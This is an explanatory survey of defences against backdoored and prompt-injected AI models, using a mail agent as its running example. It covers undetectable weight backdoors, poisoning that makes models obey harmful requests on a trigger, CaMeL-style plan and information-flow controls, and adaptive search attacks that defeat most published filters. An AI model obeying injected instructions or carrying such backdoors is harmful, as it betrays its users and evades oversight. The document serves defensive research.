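$$M(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{z}) \approx M(\mathbf{x})$$

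The key makes the network treat two different inputs as nearly the same, which could produce a false match in an image-matching system. The backdoors of 2022 instead make the network treat similar inputs as different.

The guarantee is statistical, so it holds even against a detector with unlimited computing time. No test can distinguish the two kinds of model with an advantage greater than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million inputs ($n$) compressed to a thousand numbers ($m$), this bound is about 3%. Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a demonstration network on small pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs compressed to 256 numbers. There the same expression gives 57%, which is a weak guarantee, and they leave the exact figure for such cases to future work.

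Having the key can give a huge advantage. In a test with a single layer, 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted change moved the output by $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best change found by three search algorithms moved it by 0.03. At that strength the statistical guarantee no longer holds, although Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that every efficient test would still fail. The theorem doesn't cover the gateway's classifier, because reducing everything to one score doesn't preserve distances.

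In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attack models closest to those in ordinary use. They plant a backdoor in the final layers of image classifiers that someone else has trained, including vision transformers, and hide the change with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Across three datasets, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 corresponds to guessing.

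Their theorem compares the backdoored model with the same model plus innocent noise, not with the model as its trainer released it. They argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy version, because under mild conditions the noise doesn't change any classification. But a model-sharing platform might be willing to reject any classifier whose weights contain unexplained noise, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

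| Work | Models covered | What the detector sees | What the undetectability proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Any classifier | Outputs | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Weights and training data | Hardness of planted clique |
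| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network obfuscated after training | Weights | One-way functions and secure obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Weights | Hardness of sparse PCA, a problem related to planted clique |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random compressing first layer | Weights, with unlimited time | Nothing unproved |

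*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier backdoor construction for transformer language models. No efficient attacker can trigger the backdoor without the key, even with the weights. The construction hides the trigger but not the backdoor's existence. Therefore, none of these results gives a white-box undetectable backdoor for a language model released in the usual form, such as the one behind the mail agent.

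### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Undetectable backdoors may still be removable. The researcher Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorems, compares removing them to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that further training, the obvious way to remove a backdoor from a model, can fail completely. An attacker can rewrite any neural network as another of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors can also survive further training. Choudhary and colleagues found that further training reduced the success of their own attack in some configurations, but not reliably.

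Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program should multiply its input by a fixed number, working with remainders modulo $N$, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. An attacker picks an input $x$ where it fails. The user draws a random number $u$ and computes

$$f(x) = f(x + u) - f(u)$$

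Both inputs on the right are uniformly random, so the attacker's choice of $x$ does not affect whether the program handles them correctly. The probability that at least one answer is wrong is at most 30%. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user never learns which inputs were bad.

Their method for real-valued linear functions works similarly. It picks two random points on a line through $x$, chosen so that each on its own looks like an ordinary input. It extrapolates linearly from the model's answers at these points to estimate the answer at $x$, then repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features $n$, and the defender needs no labelled data.

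The defence assumes nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the defender can test. Its security also requires the true answers to lie close to a linear function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give similar methods for polynomials and for functions that consist of a few strong patterns, such as shallow decision trees. For the latter, the defender uses the untrusted model only to identify which patterns matter, then estimates their strength from fresh data. They also prove that no defence of this kind can work for every distribution of inputs and answers.

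The mail gateway is far from meeting these conditions. The basic linear method can multiply errors by $20n$, so with 4,000 features, keeping the error below 0.1 at an input the attacker chooses would require a model accurate to about one part in a million on most other inputs. Malware is also not known to follow a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow tree.

Randomised smoothing combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested a version of it as a defence against backdoors. It neutralises input changes well below the noise level if the true answers vary smoothly. But a vendor who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes. The vendor can also corrupt the model's answers in a whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that most of the noisy copies get the same wrong answer and smoothing certifies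 that answer as robust.

Another option is to detect the trigger at run time. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game between a defender and an attacker who changes a function on a randomly chosen trigger. The defender can win efficiently for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, and for some others. For general programs of polynomial size, secure obfuscation makes an efficient defence impossible. The game assumes a random trigger, but a malware author would choose the trigger deliberately.

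*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a method that removes a backdoor from a language model by editing its weights, but only after someone has identified the trigger. The experiments used a limited set of synthetic poisoning attacks, so they provide little evidence of whether the method would work against a vendor who expects it.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

If inspection can't show whether a finished model has a backdoor, the customer can ask for evidence of how the vendor made it. The easiest evidence to provide is a cryptographic hash, a checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. A matching hash shows that the customer has the vendor's file, if the customer got the hash by a route the attacker doesn't control. Model size is hardly an obstacle, because the computer only has to read the file once, and a model with 7 billion parameters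 at two bytes each fills 14 gigabytes.

In model signing, the vendor computes the model file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature establishes that someone who held the private key signed exactly this file. That person may have been a thief, or an employee who knew nothing about the training data. A model trained on poisoned data is still poisoned after signing, and anyone who repairs its weights without the private key invalidates the signature.

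Signatures are most useful when one party gets a model from another. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, and an attacker may offer an altered copy of a popular one. The attacker does not have to change the weights. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes attacks through pickle, a Python file format that can contain code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. The article recommends using formats such as safetensors and loading untrusted files in isolated environments. Formats that hold only numbers keep out hidden code, but not learned backdoors, which are stored in the weights.

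A build record goes further back, listing the hashes of the training data, the code, the settings and the resulting weights. The organisation that ran the training signs it, which proves that the organisation made the record but not that the record is true. An outsider could check it by training the model again, but because of floating-point rounding, even a faithful rerun may produce slightly different weights and therefore a different hash. The checker then has to reproduce the original environment exactly or accept an approximate match, in which case tampering could go unnoticed. The record must also state where the random numbers came from, because the white-box attacks of 2022 need to change only those numbers.

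Even a truthful record only identifies the data, so somebody still has to judge whether the data are sound. Banerjee and Aarne call this data auditing. They recommend filters to catch poisoned content, and records of which data the developer used and where the data came from. They consider both underdeveloped.

Reading a random sample of documents is a poor substitute for filtering them. Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents, the number in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, in a collection of 100 million. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 2.5% chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 1.2 million and would still have to recognise the poisoned document when she saw it.

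### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Hashes and signatures cover files, but the mail agent's owner never receives a file. She sends prompts to a provider and has to trust that the advertised model answers them. Hardware attestation can help. A processor with a key from its manufacturer measures the software it has loaded and signs the result. If the software also hashes the weights before using them, the owner learns that a genuine processor loaded this program and these weights. She would notice if the provider swapped the model or changed the software, which could matter for a backdoor triggered by the runtime environment.

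The processor does the model's calculations at nearly its normal speed, since it doesn't have to prove each one. But the owner has to trust the manufacturer and assume that the key inside the chip is secret and the program has no bugs. The attestation doesn't show whether the weights are safe.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed network produces the output $y$ from the input $x$. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights. The customer can be almost certain that the calculation was correct, but this does not rule out a backdoor, because the provider can produce an equally valid proof when a backdoored network responds to its trigger.

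The amount of computation needed to produce a proof depends mainly on how many operations the proof must cover. If each weight is used in one multiplication per file, a proof of a verdict by the largest of the competition's malware classifiers must cover about 1.5 million multiplications. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion multiplications per token, or 3.5 trillion for a 500-token reply. Proof systems also generally work with whole numbers, so the provider has to run or simulate a quantised version of its model.

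A proof of training shows that running a stated algorithm on committed data with stated random numbers produced the committed weights. It is the only method here that would expose a vendor who secretly replaced the training algorithm, even if the backdoor itself is undetectable. The proof does not rule out manipulated random numbers, for which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues name three remedies. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest.

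They noted in 2022 that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. Training alone needs roughly three times as many multiplications per token as inference, so training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ multiplications, some six billion times as many as the 500-token reply.

It would take less computation to prove a few facts about the finished weights, for example that they stay below some size or that most are zero. Researchers can already do this in zero knowledge, but *ServeGuard* (2026) observes that a hidden payload can satisfy all such limits.

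An undetectable backdoor can serve as evidence of a model's origin. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, only the trainer knows $\mathbf{z}$, so a company could prove that it trained a disputed model by revealing $\mathbf{z}$ and letting anyone run the model on two inputs. The proof would also show that the company planted a backdoor. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments with signature-based backdoors in image classifiers for similar purposes, including watermarking and tracking who uses a model.

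Proofs of training also work only if the customer can specify the right training. A bank that has its own data and algorithm and only rents computers can do this. The gateway's owner also buys the vendor's expertise, including its choice of samples, labels and training method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider that case much harder and leave it to future work.

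## Proofs about the software around a model

The mail agent's owner can't prove anything useful about the model's weights, and no test can rule out a backdoor in them. But she can plan for the worst case, in which an attacker writes every word the model produces. The program that acts on those words is ordinary code, so she can prove things about it.

Suppose the program checks every outgoing message and refuses to send a file from the payroll folder outside the company. Let $P(M, x)$ be the sequence of actions that the program takes with model $M$ and incoming mail $x$. The property is then

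$$\forall M\; \forall x:\; P(M, x) \text{ contains no forbidden transfer}$$

The proof shows that every route to the mail server goes through the check and that the check is correct. It doesn't depend on the internals of $M$, so the property holds even if $M$ has an undetectable backdoor or confuses two people called Anna.

But a fixed ban can block legitimate uses and miss other leaks. The employee may need to send the payroll file to an outside accountant, and a stranger who can't get that file may take the draft contracts instead. Newer systems therefore check where information came from and who may see it.

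### CaMeL on the mail agent

The best-known of these systems is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts and extends it. Suppose the employee writes, "Send last month's sales figures to the address in Anna's latest email."

A planner model receives this request and a description of the available tools, but no mail. It writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

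```
message = latest_email(sender="Anna")
address = ask_reader("Find Anna's address", message)
figures = get_file("sales_september")
send_email(to=address, attachment=figures)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs these lines. On the second line, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. Suppose Anna's email quotes a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but the program has no line that opens the payroll folder, and the planner, which could have written one, never receives the email. The stranger therefore can't add an action to the plan, a property called control-flow integrity.

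The stranger can still get the quarantined model to return his own address. The program would then run as planned and send him the sales figures. To defend against this attack, CaMeL's interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, a policy (a short Python function) checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. The policy for sending mail might require that the address come from the employee's own request or that the recipient already be a permitted reader of the file, which would rule out the stranger's address.

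If Anna is a customer, her real address may not meet them either. The policy can't distinguish an address Anna wrote from one the stranger planted, because both came from the same email. The employee has to type the address herself or approve an exception.

### Information-flow control

Tracking data with labels like these is called information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner outputs one action at a time instead of a whole program. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and passes the planner only the variable's name.

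Every value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers. A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it:

$$\{\text{employee}, \text{Anna}, \text{Ben}\} \cap \{\text{employee}, \text{Ben}, \text{Carla}\} = \{\text{employee}, \text{Ben}\}$$

One policy allows an action with consequences only if the request for it is trusted. Another allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

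For some tasks, the planner needs information from the mail, such as whether it contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. A single bit is too small to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planner receive the answer, although the stranger can still influence whether it is yes or no.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the company's data that look the same to an attacker, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, and let $g$ be the combined effect of the actions that the agent took on $d_1$. Then

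$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

Repeating the same actions with different secrets would therefore show the attacker nothing new. But the choice of actions can reveal a secret. If the agent writes to a recruiter only when a salary exceeds some limit, even a blank message reveals something about the salary. A stronger property, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker observes depend on the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because the agent could hardly send anything to outsiders after reading anything confidential.

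CaMeL blocks the simple form of the salary leak, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an indirect version that it misses. The program starts with two public variables, both true. If the salary is high, it sets the first to false. If the first is still true, it sets the second to false. It then sends a message if the second is true. When the salary is high, the program skips the assignment to the second variable, so CaMeL never marks that variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the salary is high.

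A stranger would have trouble getting such lines into a plan, since the planner doesn't read the stranger's mail. The example still shows that CaMeL's tracking is unsound for some programs, and Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no soundness theorem comparable to the one for FIDES. Their LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that run code a model has just written, and checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The interpreter in the theorem is also the program that calls the model, so there is much less room for a mismatch between proof and program than with neural network verifiers. The theorem still allows a program to leak information by whether it finishes.

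### Comparison with an agent that never obeys strangers

Noninterference would forbid disclosures of private data that a useful agent makes on purpose, such as telling anyone who requests a meeting when an employee is free. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent couldn't also leak. An injected order that makes the agent send the calendar doesn't violate this condition, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the same information. An order that makes it add a password-reset code does, because the reference agent couldn't leak the code.

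Dongol's main theorem concerns a monitor that, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, removes every tool an injection could use. This is close to the rule from Willison and Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text. Dongol proves in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that the monitor makes every fixed plan relatively secure, whichever text the model mistakes for an instruction. The monitor must remove the tools immediately, because if the agent reads the stranger's email and then a secret before losing its sending tool, an injected message can go out in the meantime.

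The theorem assumes that each injection causes at most one tool call, and that whether the model obeys it does not depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker learns the content and order of messages but not their timing. The theory does not cover agents that choose each action as they go. It also excludes attacks that do damage without leaking anything, so an agent that deletes the whole mailbox on a stranger's orders could still count as relatively secure.

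### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat environments. Some of the data the agent reads can contain injected instructions. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent on it, both using GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the number of successful attacks after they corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand.

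| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks even on the ordinary agent, but they also kept it from completing many tasks. Under the same policies, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues emphasise this comparison, but an owner deciding whether to adopt FIDES would also want to know that the unprotected agent completed 84%. FIDES did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks under the policies with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with a weaker one.

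A better model can't recover some of the lost tasks. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. The mail agent would have the same problem with a request to "do what the supplier's email asks".

The zeros in the table depend on how Costa and colleagues counted attacks and labeled data. They didn't count attacks that the policies permitted or that changed only the text of an answer. They also marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which a real data owner couldn't do because she doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

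According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks, but tests with its policies switched on are less favourable. Garby and colleagues found that the policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with policies and Claude Haiku 4.5, without any attacks, it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. The failures were partly due to the model, since 22 tasks failed both with and without their extension because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Garby and colleagues' own agent, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

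In the newest study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. They used CaMeL without policies, so only the separation of the planner from untrusted text protected the agents. CaMeL reduced the attacks' success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so AgentDojo can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds to that model. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

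All these tests used attacks that weren't designed to defeat the system being tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports preliminary results for one defence outside the model. The attack success rate stayed low, at 2.6% under an adaptive attack compared with 4.2% before. The test was very small and did not include CaMeL.

### Agents that pass text to each other

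The attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL all exploited an agent's trust in its user's request. In a system of several agents, that "user" may be another agent. Suppose a coordinating agent gets a summary of a stranger's email and tells a mail-sending agent, "Send Julie this summary", followed by the text. The mail-sending agent's planner treats the whole message as a trusted request, including any instructions from the stranger that ended up in the summary.

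Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem affects every system in which two or more agents can freely pass results to each other and a tool returns untrusted data. Some request to such a system will let untrusted text change the plan, even if each agent has control-flow integrity on its own. Their remedy sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after this change, but it reduced task success on the industrial benchmark by another 3.2 points on average.

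### Verified policy engines

A policy check is only as reliable as the software that evaluates it. Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules separately from an application's code. The application requests a decision from Cedar's engine before a sensitive operation. For example, a mail program could check whether an agent working for an employee may send a particular file to a particular recipient.

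*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Cedar's developers checked its engine. They wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved properties of the model, finding and fixing four bugs in the part that validates policies. The production engine is written in Rust, so they also ran it and the Lean model on the same random inputs and compared the answers. This testing could miss a rare disagreement, so it doesn't prove that the engine always matches the model.

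Cedar's rules also translate exactly into logical formulas, which *Cedar* (2024) calls a sound and complete encoding. A program can then prove that a rewritten set of rules grants the same permissions as the old one. This would catch the error if an administrator tidied up the rules and accidentally gave outsiders access to the payroll folder. It would not catch the error if the old rules already gave them access.

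Neither Cedar's decisions nor CaMeL's policies naturally express requirements about a whole task, such as "every ticket that the agent opens must eventually be closed". Nikolaou and colleagues check such requirements before the agent does anything. Their extension turns CaMeL's plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and searches them for a violation. For the mail agent, a rule could be

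$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{send} \Rightarrow \text{approved})$$

which means that on all paths, at every point, the agent sends a message only if an approval step has come before. In a test with seven deliberately faulty plans for handling a security incident, the extension caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so they expected a difference of this kind.

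### Simple controllers that take over

Control engineers used a similar strategy long before language models. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs a machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the complex one can cause an accident.

Let $R$ be a set of safe states in which the simple controller can keep the machine indefinitely, and let $F(s, u)$ be the state that follows $s$ after command $u$. The monitor accepts the complex controller's command only if

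$$F(s, u) \in R$$

and otherwise uses the simple controller's command, which also leads to a state in $R$. A machine that starts in $R$ therefore never leaves it, whatever the complex controller does.

For example, suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 40 metres. If the learned controller issues a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, the car will travel 2 metres and then need 40.8 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away. The proof covers any learned controller, but it assumes that the brakes slow the car as specified, so its guarantee may not hold on ice.

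The mail agent can fall back more easily, by saving a draft and waiting for the employee. The monitor has to act before the message is sent, because no controller can recall it afterward. A stranger can also trigger the fallback on purpose by sending mail that makes the agent keep attempting forbidden actions, so that it gets no work done.

### Code from untrusted authors

An outside contractor or an AI system may write the program around the model. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, in which a supplier delivers a program with a proof that it obeys the customer's rules. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for AI-written software extends this idea.

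The essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* argues that such proofs exclude even attacks that nobody has thought of. Suppose a service adds positive numbers, and someone has proved that it only ever returns positive numbers. An attacker who could inject arbitrary code could make the service return zero, and the proof would be false. A correct proof therefore rules out code injection, even though it isn't mentioned in the specification. Almost any specification works, as long as it forbids something that injected code could make the program do.

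The argument works against an attacker who would gain complete control, but a hostile author can do harm with less. For example, he can write a program that meets a specification by never sending the payroll file to outsiders, but sends him the draft contracts. The proof would be correct, but the customer would be protected only against what she had thought to forbid. The essay acknowledges that people sometimes overlook part of a specification, such as leaks through timing. It also limits its claim about learned components to cases where they are replaceable details of a larger system.

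### Harm that the rules permit

If the employee asks for a summary of a supplier's email, the agent only has to show her some text. An instruction injected into the email can make the quarantined model report a false change of bank details, and she may then pay the thief herself, without any forbidden data flow or policy failure. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the gaps in CaMeL's security, along with its trust in the user's initial prompt. If the employee pastes a paragraph from a website into her request, the planner treats it as her own words.

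An attacker can also steer the agent into a harmful branch of a legitimate plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes branches for what might appear, such as "if there is a cookie notice, dismiss it". An attacker can then disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent clicks it and opens the attacker's site. Policies are hard to write for such agents because a command to click at certain coordinates looks the same whether it logs in or deletes a file. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without CaMeL.

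Even with well-defined tools, someone has to write the policies and labels. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's tools and 46 functions whose output needs labels, to cover 97 simulated tasks. A company would have to maintain its own set as its tools and staff change. A language model could draft them, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a security system that relies on a model for its policies or labels can't give strong guarantees, because a patient attacker will eventually find a way around the model.

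Strict rules are the easiest to prove secure. Dongol notes that a monitor which denies every action is trivially secure under his definition, so an owner has to measure separately how much work the agent still gets done.

Owners often make strict rules bearable by letting the employee approve exceptions, but Dongol shows that the safety of this depends on exactly what she approves. If she approves only "one message", an injected call can use up the approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks her real reply. Approving the exact recipient and text stops the attacker from choosing what goes out, though he may still learn from the timing whether a secret matches her reply, a much smaller leak. This works only if she reads what she is approving, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many of these requests get tired of checking them.

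## Attack experiments

In an attack experiment, someone is assigned to break the system. CaMeL's near-zero attack success rates come from attacks that were not designed to defeat it, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

A success and a failure in such an experiment carry very different weight. Suppose the mail agent's owner claims that no stranger's email can make it send the payroll file. Let $A$ be the set of attacks that her threat model allows, and let $S(a)$ mean that attack $a$ succeeds. Her claim is

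$$\forall a \in A:\; \neg S(a)$$

A single successful attack email disproves the claim that no such email will work. Failed attempts, even a thousand of them, are evidence only about the emails tested, and that evidence is inconclusive because the same email can fail on one run and succeed on the next.

Experts can also reach a wrong negative result by stopping too early. In 2025, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that does tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. After further analysis, it combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

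A reported success needs checking too. The attack must belong to $A$, so one that requires the model's weights doesn't refute a claim about strangers who can only send mail. The scoring must also be correct, since an automated attacker may learn to fool the scorer instead of the system.

### Why the attacker should know the defence

Many developers test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. These attacks are older than the defence, and the defence's designers may have used similar ones to build it. Real attackers study the finished defence, then look for something it misses. An adaptive attack imitates this, so it is the proper test of a claim about how well a defence resists attackers.

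*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher's users should assume the enemy knows how it works. Researchers on image classifiers learned the same lesson when variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think tests of language models are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago.

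The attacks targeted 12 defences of four kinds. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some use a second model as a filter, and some rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Eight of the 12 are meant to stop prompt injection in agents, and the other four include two defences against jailbreaks.

All the attacks repeatedly propose a text, score the result and keep the promising texts. In the search attack, a language model writes new candidates after seeing how earlier ones did, with at most 800 queries to the defended system per scenario. In another version, the attacking model learns from the scores over 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. More than 500 people also took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

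Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a published rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in 100% of cases.

The results on AgentDojo depend heavily on the choice of attack. Nasr and colleagues used 80 samples from three AgentDojo environments, leaving out banking. The table gives percentages for two models. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's standard attack text, which never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

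| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
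| PromptGuard (filter) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

The fixed attack never succeeds against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, but the search attack succeeds three times out of four. PIGuard is the most effective defence for Gemini, but it roughly halves the number of tasks the agent completes.

Spotlighting, a prompt-based defence, lowered the search attack's success against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that such defences add no robustness. They ran the search only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs. They expect the attack to succeed with a larger budget, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A defence that makes attacks take more effort may still be worth having if the owner's likely attackers are impatient.

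### How much help the attackers had

A defender could object that these attackers saw more than a real attacker might. The search attack received the filters' confidence scores, and the human contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A stranger who emails the mail agent may learn only whether a file arrives.

Nasr and colleagues chose this access because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Their MELON results suggest that secrecy helps only somewhat. Against one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence's design and 95% with it. The contestants broke every challenge without knowing whether a defence was present.

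People and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. People did better partly because hundreds of them could try a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

The contest also shows why a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In one pair of challenges against GPT-5 Mini, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded, with or without Prompt Sandwiching, but the contestants as a group still broke the scenario. At that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success.

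None of this contradicts the results for CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because, in most of the scenarios, the agent settles on its plan before it reads any injected text, so their attack would certainly have failed. They suggest testing such designs on tasks where the plan depends on untrusted data.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Testers can also attack the training data, but each attempt requires training a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment on pretraining, the stage where a language model learns from a huge collection of text.

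Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, producing 72 models in total.

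The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is to a language model. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

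Gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker, so Souly and colleagues also tried other behaviours. They resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In separate experiments, they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, so that two models obeyed harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. For one of the models, this held as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

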